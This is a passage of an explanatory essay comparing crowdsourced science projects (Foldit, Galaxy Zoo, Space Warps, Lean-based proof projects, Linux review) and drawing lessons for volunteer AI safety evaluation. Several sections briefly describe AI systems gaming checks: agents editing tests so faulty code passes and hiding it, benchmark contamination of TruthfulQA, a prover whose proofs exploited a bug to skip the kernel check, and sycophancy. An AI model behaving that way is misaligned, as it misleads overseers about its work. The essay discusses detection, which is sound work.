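| Helix bundles, after the first three rules | 12 | 6 |
| More varied shapes, before the changes to deal with strain | 37 | 4 |
| Designs made after those changes | 97 | 46 |
| Total | 146 | 56 |

The 56 successful designs came from 36 players and included 20 different folds, one of which nobody had seen in a natural protein. Detailed structures of four designs closely matched the players' models. Five of the successful designs were not top scorers, and the scientists noticed them only because players had marked them as favourites.

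Exploiting the score also turned out to be useful, because the correction for strained backbones became part of Rosetta itself and helped scientists who had never played the game. Koepnick and colleagues thought players were especially good at finding such flaws because they were trying to get a high score, while scientists were trying to solve a particular problem and stayed with what they knew. But players could find the flaws only because the scientists looked closely at the winning designs and tested some.

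### Why a score needs an independent check

A score can guide volunteers only if someone has another way to check whether the winning solutions are good. The score has to be quick and take little computing power because players use it constantly, but the other check can be slow and expensive because scientists need it for only a few solutions. Making 146 proteins in a laboratory is a lot of work, but making every design that players tried would have been impossible.

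The check also has to be independent of the score. Before testing a design in the laboratory, the scientists used Rosetta to predict how its amino acids would fold, and they rejected designs that failed. In the second set, 37 designs passed this filter, and 33 of them failed in the laboratory. The filter was probably still worth having, but it used the same software as the score, so it could have the same errors.

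Petrides and colleagues had players repair flawed models, and the solutions needed several stages of checking. Players submitted about 80,000 solutions to each puzzle. Software grouped similar solutions, kept 100 high-scoring ones, refined them against the original X-ray data and chose the one with the best R-free. The fit to the data changed significantly for only eight of the 58 proteins, and for four of those it got worse.

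The researchers then added a rule that kept the original model if it fitted the data clearly better. Under this rule, they used the players' version in 42 cases. The number of proteins with a worse fit fell from 29 to 21, but the number with better overall quality also fell, from 43 to 33. The researchers had to decide how much fit to give up for a more plausible structure, because the data alone could not determine this.

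The score lets many people propose designs, but sometimes checking and choosing among them takes experts as well as equipment. *Drugit* (2025) describes a version of Foldit in which players designed several thousand small, drug-like molecules over ten rounds. The organisers assessed these by computer, an expert panel reviewed them by hand, and chemists made and tested a selection. One molecule attached to its target protein in the way its player had intended.

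### A comparable score in AI safety

The nearest equivalent in AI safety would be an automatic test of a safety property that volunteers could rerun after each change to a model. One existing example is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021 to measure whether language models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In 2023 and 2024 the AI company Hugging Face used a multiple-choice form of the test in its public Open LLM Leaderboard, to which anyone could submit an open-weight model.

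A model's TruthfulQA score could rise without the model becoming more truthful. UltraFeedback, a popular training dataset, included questions from TruthfulQA, so training on it exposed models to part of the test. The Allen Institute for AI released a copy without those questions.

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja found a different weakness. Their *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) showed that a few simple rules could pick the right answer 79.6% of the time without using the question, because the wording of the answer choices revealed it. This was a demonstration, not a leaderboard entry, but a model that learned the same patterns would get a high score for reasons unrelated to truthfulness.

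TruthfulQA's creators responded with a new version that offers only two choices per question. Like the rules that Foldit's scientists added, this improves the scoring but does not provide an independent check. To provide one, people could ask the leading models new questions, let them answer in their own words, and compare the answers with reliable sources. This would be slow, but only the few models at the top would need it. It is harder to think of an equivalent check for a property such as honesty when nobody is watching, because a model might behave differently while being checked.

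## Combining many judgements of the same item: Galaxy Zoo and Space Warps

Foldit players always had a score to guide them, though it was sometimes misleading. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers had none, so the astronomers worked out each galaxy's label from many people's votes.

### More votes and shared mistakes

Suppose 11 people label the same image, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. With 101 such people, the majority will almost never be wrong.

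Extra votes soon stop making much difference. Bellhouse, Jaffé and colleagues (2026), in *Fishing for Jellyfish Galaxies*, asked volunteers to find galaxies that are losing gas as they fall into a cluster, some of which trail tails like a jellyfish's. In a trial with 290 galaxies, the first five votes gave a different answer from the full 20 for 10% of the classifications, and the first ten did so for 4%. The team settled on ten votes because the same effort would cover twice as many galaxies as with 20. The trial measured how stable the majority was, but not whether it was correct.

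Combining judgements helps less when people make the same mistake for the same reason. Distant galaxies look small and dim, so their spiral arms are hard to see. Lintott and colleagues noticed that volunteers in the first Galaxy Zoo tended to call such galaxies elliptical. More votes do little to correct this, because everyone is looking at the same blurred picture.

The astronomers looked for other shared biases by altering the images. Most spirals are bluer than most ellipticals, so volunteers might have learned to go by colour instead of shape. To test this, the team showed them black-and-white copies of some images and mirror images of others. Volunteers were more careful during the test than before, so comparing these votes with their earlier ones would have been unfair. The team instead compared the two kinds of altered image, since mirroring should not make a galaxy look more or less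 elliptical. Volunteers gave 56% of their votes to "elliptical" on black-and-white images and 55% on mirrored ones, so colour had only a tiny effect.

The same test showed that volunteers classified spiral arms as anticlockwise too often. Mirroring an image reverses the direction of the arms, so any preference that remains comes from the volunteers or the website, not the galaxies.

### Correcting for distance

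Galaxy Zoo 2, which ran from 2009 to 2010, asked more detailed questions about features such as bars, bulges and spiral arms. Willett, Lintott and colleagues (2013), in *Galaxy Zoo 2*, describe its 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies and how they corrected for distance. They assumed that galaxies of the same true size and brightness have the same average mix of shapes whether near or far, because the survey did not look far enough back in time for galaxies to have changed much. If the distant ones seemed to have fewer features, the cause was probably the images.

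The correction works on the ratio between the votes for two answers:

corrected ratio = observed ratio × (average ratio for nearby galaxies ÷ average ratio for distant galaxies)

Suppose nearby galaxies of a certain size and brightness get 60% "features" votes and 40% "smooth" votes on average, a ratio of 1.5. Similar distant galaxies get 40% and 60%, a ratio of about 0.67. The correction factor is 1.5 divided by 0.67, or about 2.25. If the votes for a distant galaxy split evenly, the correction raises its ratio from 1 to 2.25 and its share of "features" votes from 50% to 69%.

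Astronomers can use these corrected figures to study large groups of galaxies, but the correction can't reveal spiral arms that nobody could see in a particular image. It also requires each galaxy's distance and an assumption about what near and distant galaxies have in common, neither of which comes from the votes.

Volunteers shared another mistake that was harder to correct. When two galaxies appeared close together in the sky, volunteers often called them a merger, even if one was far behind the other. Astronomers could estimate how often this happened on average, but Willett and colleagues had no simple way to adjust the votes for individual galaxies. They published those votes uncorrected and warned people who study close pairs about the problem.

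### Weighting volunteers by agreement

Careless volunteers can also make the result of a vote wrong. Willett and colleagues tried to give such volunteers less influence by measuring how well each person agreed with everyone else.

They gave every vote a consistency score, κ, which is the average of one number for each possible answer. For the answer the volunteer chose, the number is the share of all votes that answer received. For every other answer, it is one minus that answer's share. If three possible answers received 70%, 20% and 10% of the votes, someone who chose the first would score (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.8, someone who chose the second 0.47, and someone who chose the third 0.4.

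The volunteer's weight, w, then depended on their average consistency over all their votes:

w = min(1, (average κ ÷ 0.6)^8.5)

Anyone with an average of at least 0.6 kept a full vote. Below that, the weight fell steeply, so someone with an average of 0.5 had about a fifth of a vote. The researchers recalculated the vote shares with the new weights and repeated the process until the results settled.

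About 95% of volunteers kept their full weight, and about 1% had a weight below 0.01. The people with the lowest weights had classified fewer than ten galaxies each on average, so they would have had little influence even at full weight. Across all questions and galaxies, weighting changed the average vote share by about 0.003.

A larger effect might not have been an improvement, because this kind of weighting gives more influence to volunteers who agree with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. In the first Galaxy Zoo, Lintott and colleagues used a similar method, which raised the number of galaxies with at least 80% of the vote for "elliptical" from about 185,000 to 219,000. Volunteers already tended to choose "elliptical" when an image was unclear, so some of the added agreement may have been on the wrong answer.

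Bellhouse and colleagues tested the idea against expert classifications of all 403 galaxies in one of their clusters. Reducing the weight of people who often disagreed with the majority made the results slightly worse. They thought this was probably because jellyfish galaxies are hard to recognise, so the volunteers who could spot the less obvious ones were in the minority. They instead halved the weight of votes from people who had classified fewer than ten galaxies, but this made a negligible difference once they had tuned the share of votes needed for each label.

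*Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) collected almost four million classifications of images from a deep survey of the northern sky, and dropped the weighting of volunteers. The old formula would have reduced the weight given to the classifications of only 0.8% of the volunteers who had logged in.

In earlier versions of Galaxy Zoo, weighting was mainly used to remove a few people who labelled hundreds of images "star or artifact". That answer led straight to the next picture, so it was the quickest way to see more galaxies or reach a high count. In Cosmic Dawn, the astronomers added follow-up questions to that answer to learn more about faulty images, and the researchers then found no cases of the old behaviour. This was not a planned test, but the added questions seem to have solved the problem that weighting was meant to solve.

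They did not correct for distance either. Their galaxies covered a much longer period of cosmic history, so they could not assume that near and distant ones had the same mix of shapes. They also lacked usable distance estimates for about a fifth of the objects. The published votes therefore describe how each galaxy looks in its image, and distant galaxies are more likely to look smoother than they are.

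### Gold-standard items

If the majority may be wrong, a better way to measure volunteers' skill is to mix in some items whose right answers the organisers already know. The organisers can also use these "gold-standard" items to train volunteers.

Radio Galaxy Zoo used a simple method to weight volunteers' votes. A single galaxy can appear to a radio telescope as several separate patches, and volunteers had to decide which patches belonged together. According to *Radio Galaxy Zoo Data Release 1* (Wong, Garon and colleagues, 2024), registered volunteers saw the same 20 expert-classified images at regular intervals. Someone who matched the experts perfectly got five votes on each of the remaining images, and someone who did badly could get none. Volunteers who had seen fewer than five of the 20 got one vote.

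For galaxies with two patches, this raised median agreement from 0.63 to 0.69. Giving the best volunteers 10 or 20 votes added little or nothing.

Space Warps, another Zooniverse project, used gold-standard items much more thoroughly. Its volunteers searched for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies or groups of galaxies so massive that they bend light from objects behind them into arcs or multiple images. Lenses are useful for measuring dark matter but rare. Marshall, Verma and colleagues (*Space Warps*, 2015) expected about 100 in the 430,000 images they wanted to search.

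The researchers used two kinds of training image. Some were real survey pictures with simulated arcs added, so that volunteers could not recognise a training image by its background. Others were real pictures in which experts had found no lens. Volunteers clicked on anything that looked like a lens, or moved on if they saw nothing. After each training image, they learned from a message whether they had been right.

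At first, training images made up 40% of what a volunteer saw. The share fell to about 30% after 20 images, 20% after 40 and 10% after 60. The researchers kept it above zero so that people would stay alert. In their first 60 images, volunteers saw an average of nine simulated lenses, far more than they would see in the real sky. The site displayed the current frequency of simulations and repeatedly reminded volunteers that real lenses were rare, so that they would not start seeing lenses everywhere.

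### How Space Warps combined the votes

The software recorded the proportion of simulated lenses that each volunteer spotted and the proportion of empty images that they correctly passed over. Together these make up a confusion matrix, a table of how often someone gives each answer when each answer is true. Both proportions are needed because a person who clicks on everything finds every lens but gets every empty image wrong, which a single accuracy figure would hide.

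Every survey image started with a probability of 0.0002 of containing a lens, and the software updated this after each vote using Bayes' theorem. The calculation is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that there is a lens divided by the probability that there isn't. When a volunteer reports a lens,

new odds = old odds × (chance that this volunteer reports a lens when there is one ÷ chance that they report one when there isn't)

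If volunteers are right 90% of the time, whether or not an image contains a lens, they report a lens in 90% of the images that have one and 10% of those that don't. Each "lens" vote therefore multiplies the odds that the image contains a lens by 9, and each "no lens" vote divides them by 9.

| "Lens" votes in a row | Probability of a lens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 13% |
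| 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 6 | 99% |

Lenses are so rare that three good volunteers can agree they see one and still probably be wrong. A simple majority vote would not account for this rarity.

The method also adjusts for less reliable volunteers. If volunteers were right 70% of the time, each "lens" vote would multiply the odds by only 2.3, and it would take 14 votes in a row to pass 95%. Votes from someone who guessed at random would not change the odds. The software would reverse the votes of someone who was always wrong, making them as useful as votes from someone who was always right.

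An image became a candidate when its probability passed 95%. If the probability fell below one in ten million, the researchers removed the image from the site so that volunteers could spend their time on others. Images typically needed around ten votes to reach either limit. The researchers ran the analysis only once a night, so many images kept collecting votes after passing the lower limit, and about a third of the votes would have been enough.

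This calculation still treats the votes as independent. It assumes that a volunteer is equally likely to spot any lens, however faint. If a lens is too faint for almost anyone to see, several "no lens" votes have the same cause, but the software counts each as separate evidence.

### What Space Warps found and missed

Over eight months, about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications and reduced the 430,000 images to 3,381. In a second stage, about 2,000 people re-examined these candidates. The researchers made the training harder this time by using empty images that volunteers had mistaken for lenses in the first stage and leaving out the most obvious simulated lenses. They also slowed down the site and turned its background bright orange to show that the task had changed.

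Marshall and colleagues estimated that the final sample would be over 90% complete and 30% pure, meaning that it would include more than nine in ten of the lenses and that about three in ten of its candidates would be real. In their detailed results, however, 30% is the highest purity that the first stage could reach with that completeness, and the 95% threshold produced a sample that was 94% complete and 15% pure. On the second stage's training images, volunteers found almost 90% of the simulated lenses without any false alarms, although this test used only about 350 images.

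Measuring each volunteer's skill made a large difference in Space Warps, unlike in Galaxy Zoo. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if every volunteer were equally reliable, the detection rate for simulated lenses never reached 80% in the first stage or 60% in the second. It was around 90% when the software used the training images to estimate each volunteer's skill. One likely reason is that Space Warps compared volunteers' answers on those images with the correct answers, whereas Galaxy Zoo 2 compared volunteers with one another.

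All these figures depend on how closely the simulated lenses resembled real ones. The researchers deliberately left out simulated lenses that were hard to see, because they wanted to teach people what to look for. In a companion paper, *SPACE WARPS*, More, Verma and colleagues (2015) checked the results against 59 real lenses that astronomers had already confirmed or considered most promising. Volunteers had found only about 65% of them in the first stage.

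Many of the missed lenses had small, faint arcs hidden by the glare of the galaxy in front. An earlier computer search had found them by subtracting that galaxy's light, but the volunteers never saw the subtracted images. About half of the missed lenses from that search should have been easier to spot. The votes on the missed lenses came mostly from people whose answers carried little weight, and their many small "no" votes outweighed a few strong "yes" votes. When the researchers used only votes that substantially changed an image's probability, the detection rate rose to about 80%, but there were more false alarms.

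Experts also had to make the final selection. Three of the researchers inspected the 665 most promising images and graded each from 0 to 3. They kept 141 good candidates, of which 59 were new. The volunteers had narrowed a search too large for three people to one they could manage, and had found objects that two computer searches had missed.

### Labelling the behaviour of AI systems

Volunteers could use the same method to label AI behaviour when there is a right answer. For example, they could read records of AI agents writing software and look for cases where an agent cheated by changing a test so that faulty code would pass. Whether the agent did this is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to spot. Several people could read each record, and researchers could combine their votes as Space Warps did.

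Good gold-standard items would be harder to make. Researchers could plant cheating in real records, just as the astronomers planted arcs in real images, but the planted cases would have to match the style of the other records, or volunteers would learn to spot them. Researchers would also need innocent cases that look suspicious, such as an agent that changed a test because the user asked it to. They could take these from the false alarms in the first stage of labelling, which would show what people tend to mistake for cheating.

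It would be even harder to find records that certainly contain no cheating. Experts can be fairly sure that a picture contains no visible lens, but an agent may have hidden what it did. Organisers would also need to replace gold-standard items as AI systems found new ways to cheat, and to keep the items private so that they did not end up in training data, as TruthfulQA's questions did.

The missed lenses suggest that researchers would also need a separate set of confirmed cases of real cheating, discovered in another way, to estimate how much volunteers miss. A high detection rate on planted cheating would show only that volunteers can find the kinds that researchers thought to plant. Astronomers had 59 known lenses to check against, but no such set would exist for a behaviour that nobody has yet caught outside planted examples.

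Redundancy would also take much more time. A volunteer can dismiss an empty patch of sky in seconds, but might need 20 minutes to read an agent's record. At ten readings each, 1,000 records would take more than 3,300 hours. Shorter extracts would help, but only if volunteers could recognise cheating without seeing the rest of the record.

Judgements of harm raise a different problem, because when people disagree about whether a chatbot's joke is offensive, there may be no fact that would settle it. Experts disagree about galaxies too. When members of Wong and colleagues' team checked 1,000 of the less clear-cut radio classifications, they disagreed with one another on about 10%. But those disagreements have a correct answer, since the patches of radio emission either come from the same galaxy or don't.

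Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of disagreement in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. They analysed 252 people's ratings of the safety of 1,340 chatbot conversations. The ratings come from DICES, a public dataset that also records the raters' backgrounds. Judgements varied with combinations of ethnicity, gender and age, and the combined effect of ethnicity and gender was particularly strong among South Asian and East Asian women.

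Random mistakes would not follow such a pattern, so at least some of the disagreement had a cause other than carelessness. Different values may explain it, but people may also have understood the instructions differently or noticed different things in the same conversation.

Averaging the judgements would discard information about who made them. Suppose 30 out of 100 people call a reply harmful. They might be 30 careless people, or nearly everyone in the group that the reply insults. A majority vote would label the reply safe in both cases.

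Weighting could make this worse. If the gold-standard answers reflected the majority's view of harm, the Space Warps method would treat the minority as unskilled and give their votes less weight. In the extreme case, it would count their objections as evidence that a reply was harmless.

One way to avoid this is to publish how the votes split and who cast them, instead of a single label. Galaxy Zoo publishes the share of votes for every answer, so astronomers can choose their own thresholds. An AI developer would still have to decide how many objections, and from whom, should be enough to change a model's behaviour, but that decision would at least be visible.

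It also helps to separate what a reply contains from whether it is acceptable. Galaxy Zoo 2 asked whether a galaxy looked "smooth and rounded, with no sign of a disk", which people could answer without knowing any astronomy. Similarly, volunteers could say whether a chatbot's reply names a particular drug and gives a dose, and researchers could test them on gold-standard replies, where the answer is already known. Those tests can't measure who is right about whether the chatbot should give that information to a stranger.

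## Letting software check each contribution: the Equational Theories Project

Galaxy Zoo's astronomers collected dozens of votes per image because they could not rely on any one volunteer's answer. A mathematical proof needs only one check if the checker is reliable. In the Polymath projects, a few experts did the checking by reading what everyone else wrote.

*How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Hartnett, 2026) reports that Polymath projects could not grow beyond what their moderators could read. Gowers had hoped that a larger crowd would bring more lucky ideas, but it also brought more mistakes, and the only protection was for a moderator to check all the work carefully. On a panel in 2014, Tao predicted that mathematicians would one day work in groups of hundreds and that computers would check the results. The other prize-winning mathematicians on the panel found this hard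 to believe.

### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in the software's own language. Tao chose one called Lean. A contributor writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean translates both into a much simpler logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from definitions and theorems it has already checked.

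*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) explains why software checking suits a crowd of strangers. If the kernel works properly, it doesn't matter whether a professor, an anonymous volunteer or another computer program wrote the proof. Kernel bugs are rare, and a second, independently written checker can guard against them.

But writing proofs this way is slow. When Tao learned Lean in October 2023, he thought he could translate one of his own ten-page proofs in a week, but it took him nearly a month. The hard parts were fairly easy to translate, while steps too obvious to mention on paper took a surprising amount of work. For example, he had to search Lean's library for a result showing that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3.

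That November, Tao invited volunteers to help translate a longer proof, of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which he had just completed with Gowers and two others. Yaël Dillies, a PhD student, drew up an outline in 13 sections. Tao then broke the argument into intermediate results with proofs of about five lines each, compared with perhaps 20 lines in an ordinary paper. He posted lists of these, and people replied to claim them. Kim Morrison finished one small task 46 minutes after Tao posted it, and the whole project took about three weeks. Johan Commelin, who directs Lean's mathematical library, pointed out that Tao's fame had attracted much of the help.

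### Twenty-two million small questions

Those volunteers were translating a finished proof. Tao started the Equational Theories Project to find out whether a crowd using Lean could also answer new questions.

The questions are about operations, which, like addition, are rules for combining two things to get a third. The symbol ⋄ stands for any such operation. A law is an equation that holds whatever values its letters take, such as the commutative law, x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. One law implies another if every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second.

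The law x = x ⋄ y means that combining x with anything gives back x. Since y can be anything, replacing it with y ⋄ x gives x = x ⋄ (y ⋄ x). The first law therefore implies the second.

A single counterexample is enough to show that one law does not imply another. For example, joining words end to end shows that the associative law, (x ⋄ y) ⋄ z = x ⋄ (y ⋄ z), does not imply the commutative law. Joining words obeys the associative law because the grouping makes no difference, but it breaks the commutative law because the order matters, as "sunflower" and "flowersun" show.

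Apart from trivial variations, 4,694 laws use the operation at most four times. Each might imply any of the other 4,693, so there are 22,028,942 possible implications. About 37% turned out to be true.

The participants could infer many answers from others. If one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first also implies the third. One counterexample can also settle many questions. The participants tested every operation on sets of up to four elements, and 524 of these operations disproved over 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. They wrote Lean proofs for 10,657 implications and 586,925 non-implications, and the other answers follow from these.

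Tao announced the project on 25 September 2024, and within days the volunteers had settled more than 99% of the questions. Hartnett gives the number left at several stages up to the end of March 2025, and Bolan and colleagues give the date on which the project finished:

| Date | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Late October 2024 | 238 |
| Late November 2024 | 138 |
| New year | about 30 |
| End of March 2025 | 4 |
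| 14 April 2025 | 0 |

Many people stopped contributing as the remaining questions became fewer and harder. The hardest was whether x = (y ⋄ y) ⋄ ((y ⋄ x) ⋄ y) implies x = x ⋄ ((x ⋄ x) ⋄ (x ⋄ x)). It does not, but proving this took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean by several contributors. The group also asked the same 22 million questions for finite sets only, and answered all but two, which are mirror images of each other.

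Some mathematicians doubted the answers were worth having. John Baez called the project "a colossal waste of time", though he added that he felt the same way about college football. Tao later asked him about a construction the participants had developed, a variant of a standard tool called cohomology, and Baez admitted he had never seen it.

### From a posted task to a merged proof

More than 50 people contributed. They worked through GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and each task went through the same steps:

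1. An organiser posted the task, often after a discussion in the project's chat forum.
2. A volunteer claimed it by leaving a comment. A script made sure that only one person held a task at a time, and anyone who got stuck could give it up.
3. The volunteer wrote the proof in Lean and opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's files.
4. Automatic tests ran Lean on the new code. One further program put the proofs through the kernel again from scratch, and another, written separately from Lean's own kernel, checked them independently.
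5. A maintainer reviewed the pull request and merged it into the project.

In the earlier project, Tao had kept track of the claims by hand. Automating this gave the organisers more time to help contributors and review their work. People who knew algebra but not Lean could still take part, because someone else could translate their arguments into Lean. Translating the informal proofs exposed significant errors in many of them. Seven of the 34 authors of the final paper listed themselves as unaffiliated.

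Maintainers still had to check definitions, repair scripts, welcome newcomers and help people who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues thought that the project had started with too few maintainers. For example, participants developed their own theory of one kind of algebraic object before they realised that Lean's library already had it, and by then it was not worth redoing the work. Lean removed much of the work of integrating contributions, but the rest fell to people who needed to understand both the mathematics and the software.

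### Why it worked

Bolan and colleagues credit several features of the project for its success. The goal was exact, and everyone could see how many questions were left. The work was highly modular, so contributors could try one technique on a few laws without understanding anyone else's work. Contributors also needed little advanced mathematics or experience with Lean.

The wide range of difficulty also helped, because a method that failed on one question might still settle thousands of easier ones, whereas in most research a method that fails on the main problem yields little. The group also built up a collection of techniques for the hard cases.

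Contributors also shared one forum, one repository and one language for proofs. They built websites for exploring the results, including one where anyone could enter an operation and see which laws it obeyed. If the operation settled an open question, the site gave instructions for submitting it. The organisers did not fix the methods in advance, and someone who joined later introduced a useful theory that the first participants had not known. The organisers had hoped that chatbots would write many of the proofs, but older programs called automated theorem provers were much more useful.

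This list is a reasonable guide, but it comes from the participants in one successful project. Tao had also chosen the problem because he expected most of these features to help, so we can't tell from this project which of them mattered most. Bolan and colleagues acknowledge in slides for a 2025 talk that the conditions were as favourable as possible. In subjects where each small contribution is harder to write in Lean, the translation could delay a project.

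The project needed more than a suitable problem. According to the same slides, Tao had suggested a similar project on social media more than a year earlier, and some people found it interesting, but nobody volunteered. The second time, he led the project himself, and by then the translation project had shown what volunteers could do with Lean.

### The Busy Beaver Challenge

Another online group came to use a proof assistant less directly. It was studying Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Some of these machines eventually stop, and others run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver value is the largest number of steps that a machine with five internal states and two symbols can take before stopping when it starts on a blank tape.

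In 1989 two researchers found a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove this was the record, someone had to show that every other machine either stops within that many steps or never stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers did this for 181,385,789 machines.

Tristan Stérin started the project in 2022. Volunteers wrote programs that could each prove that a large family of machines never stops. At first, another contributor had to reproduce every program independently and get matching results, and someone had to write a proof that the method was correct. In spring 2024 a contributor using the name mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, another proof assistant. It combined much of the group's previous work with new ideas and made the old checking rules unnecessary.

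Most contributors had no academic affiliation, and some were anonymous. This mattered much less because Coq checked the proof, so nobody had to judge it by their reputations. By contrast, in 2003 Georgi Georgiev had published a program that he said left only 43 machines undecided, but others found his results hard to confirm because the program was about 6,000 lines long and undocumented. One of his techniques later became important to the proof.

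### A correct proof of the wrong statement

People who trust Coq do not need to read the whole Busy Beaver proof, but they do need to check that the theorem it proves states the intended claim. The theorem and its definitions are in a separate 121-line file, which readers can follow without knowing Coq.

Other statements are easier to get wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five collections of Lean problems used to test AI systems. Some errors came from Lean's conventions. For whole numbers that can't be negative, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula that looks right may not mean what its writer intended. Another problem included a condition that nothing could satisfy. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the theorem was trivial to prove.

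Expert review does not catch all such errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, led by researchers at Google DeepMind. People with relevant expertise review every contribution, but the project has had to correct 291 statements that did not match the intended problem. A later audit of 100 statements found 14 that were unfaithful. Four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended.

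The project looks for these errors in several ways. Contributors prove simple facts about each new definition to check that it behaves as expected. The organisers also run automated provers on the collection, because a proof or disproof of a supposedly hard problem often reveals a mistake in the statement. Writing the statement before anyone has a proof helps too. After someone announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, a formal proof could confirm it against a statement already in the collection.

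Sometimes the original question is unclear. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof, found by an AI system, that settled one reading of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that it was unclear at the time whether Erdős had intended this reading.

People can also misunderstand a proof that Lean has checked. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how its authors found a gap in their written argument after they had a complete Lean proof. They learned why the theorem was true only when they translated the Lean code back into ordinary language and discovered that the program that produced the code had repaired the gap.

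The software around a proof assistant can also cause problems. In the Equational Theories Project, programs outside Lean work out the other 21 million or so answers from the 600,000 that Lean has checked. Bolan and colleagues think Lean could do this step too, but the project has not used it for that. They also warn that a small indexing error in a script could generate many false conjectures and lead volunteers to work on them.

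### What software can check in AI safety

Some AI safety research consists of theorems. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) presents results about what a very small, single-layer transformer can compute. Transformers are the kind of network behind most language models. Lean checked the proofs, and an expert checked that each formal statement matched the claim in English. The results could help researchers who use sparse autoencoders to look for features, because these methods usually don't take into account what the network's design allows it to compute. But the results do not show that the same theory works for large trained models.

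Theorems about models also depend on assumptions. The proofs in *Sightline* (2026), a paper on applications built on language models, assume that certain clusters of data are statistically interchangeable. Lean can check what follows from this assumption, but not whether it is true of a particular application. The program that runs may also differ from the one in the proof, for example in how it rounds numbers. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a system for defining, running and verifying neural networks within Lean, which should make such differences easier to find.

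Software can also help people repeat an evaluation. In the clearest recent example, from mathematics, *Formal Conjectures* includes fixed sets of 100 problems, each tied to a particular version of Lean. Corrections go into the next release, so everyone using the old one still runs the same test. When the researchers ran several AI systems ten times each, the scores typically varied by one or two percentage points. Volunteers could publish an AI safety evaluation in the same way, with the exact questions, settings and grading code. Others could then rerun it and compare the scores, at least while the same model remained available. Open-weight models are useful here because anyone can keep a copy.

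Tests on code can catch more specific mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for common errors in Lean problems, such as division without a condition that rules out zero. Across about 10,000 problems, including different versions of the same ones, these programs produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also proved that the problem was defective. Volunteers could test the grading code of a safety evaluation by giving it answers already known to be good or bad, though these tests would find only the kinds of mistakes someone had thought to look for.

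None of this can establish whether an evaluation measures what it claims to. Even when software checks every answer, as it does for Lean problems, a score can misrepresent how well an AI system proves theorems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that faulty problem statements could make a system's score too high or too low. At least three proofs from one system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, also relied on a bug that let Lean report success without the usual kernel check.

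People can compare the code for a Lean problem with the original mathematical question, but a test of sycophancy has no original to compare it with. Software can confirm that a chatbot changed its answer in 30 out of 100 conversations after the user disagreed, but people have to decide in each case whether the chatbot was flattering the user or reasonably reconsidering.

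## Review by maintainers: Linux and other open-source software

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but automated tests of a change to an operating system show only whether the new code runs and whether it breaks anything the tests cover. A maintainer still has to judge whether the change solves a real problem and whether other people will be able to look after it for years.

### How a change gets into Linux

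Most open-source projects take contributions as pull requests on a website, but Linux kernel developers still use email. Suppose a programmer fixes a bug in how the kernel allocates memory. She writes the change as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add, with an explanation. She signs it to certify that she has the right to submit the code. She then runs a script to find out who maintains the files she changed, and emails the patch to them and to a public mailing list.

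Anyone on the mailing list can reply to a patch. Reviewers usually quote the code and object to particular lines, and the contributor revises it, sometimes several times. When the maintainer of that part of the kernel, called a subsystem, is satisfied, he adds the patch to his own copy of the source code and adds his signature to the contributor's. Another developer regularly merges the subsystems' copies into a trial version to find conflicts between them early.

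Torvalds releases a new kernel every nine or ten weeks. In the first two weeks of each cycle, called the merge window, maintainers ask him to merge the changes they have collected. Some changes go through other maintainers first. The wi-fi maintainer, for example, sends patches to the networking maintainers, who send them on to Torvalds. After the merge window he publishes test versions for about seven weeks and accepts mostly fixes.

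Linus Torvalds can't read most of the changes he merges into Linux. Linux 7.3, released in October 2026, contained 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*). Reading them at five minutes each would have taken 1,564 hours, more than the 1,512 hours in nine weeks. According to the kernel's documentation, Torvalds personally chose 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in a 2011 release and took the rest from maintainers he trusted.

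This arrangement can grow much larger than a Polymath project, where a few moderators had to read everything. Each maintainer needs to know only their regular contributors and the person they report to, and a subsystem that gets too big can split. But people further up mostly judge the maintainer who sends the code and read little of the code itself, so a mistake that gets past the subsystem maintainer will probably reach the release.

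### How much of the work is unpaid

In 2007 many people believed that volunteers wrote most of the Linux kernel. LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, matched changes to developers' employers and showed that most of the developers were paid. The unpaid share has fallen considerably since then. The first four figures below come from Linux Foundation reports, as quoted in ADTmag's *Linux at 25* (2016). The last two are counts for single releases.

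| Period or release | Changes from developers known to be unpaid |
|---|---|
| 2012 report | 14.6% |
| 2013 report | 13.6% |
| 2014 report | 11.8% |
| 2016 report | 7.7% |
| Linux 6.8 (2024) | 5.3% |
| Linux 7.0 (2026) | 4.2% |

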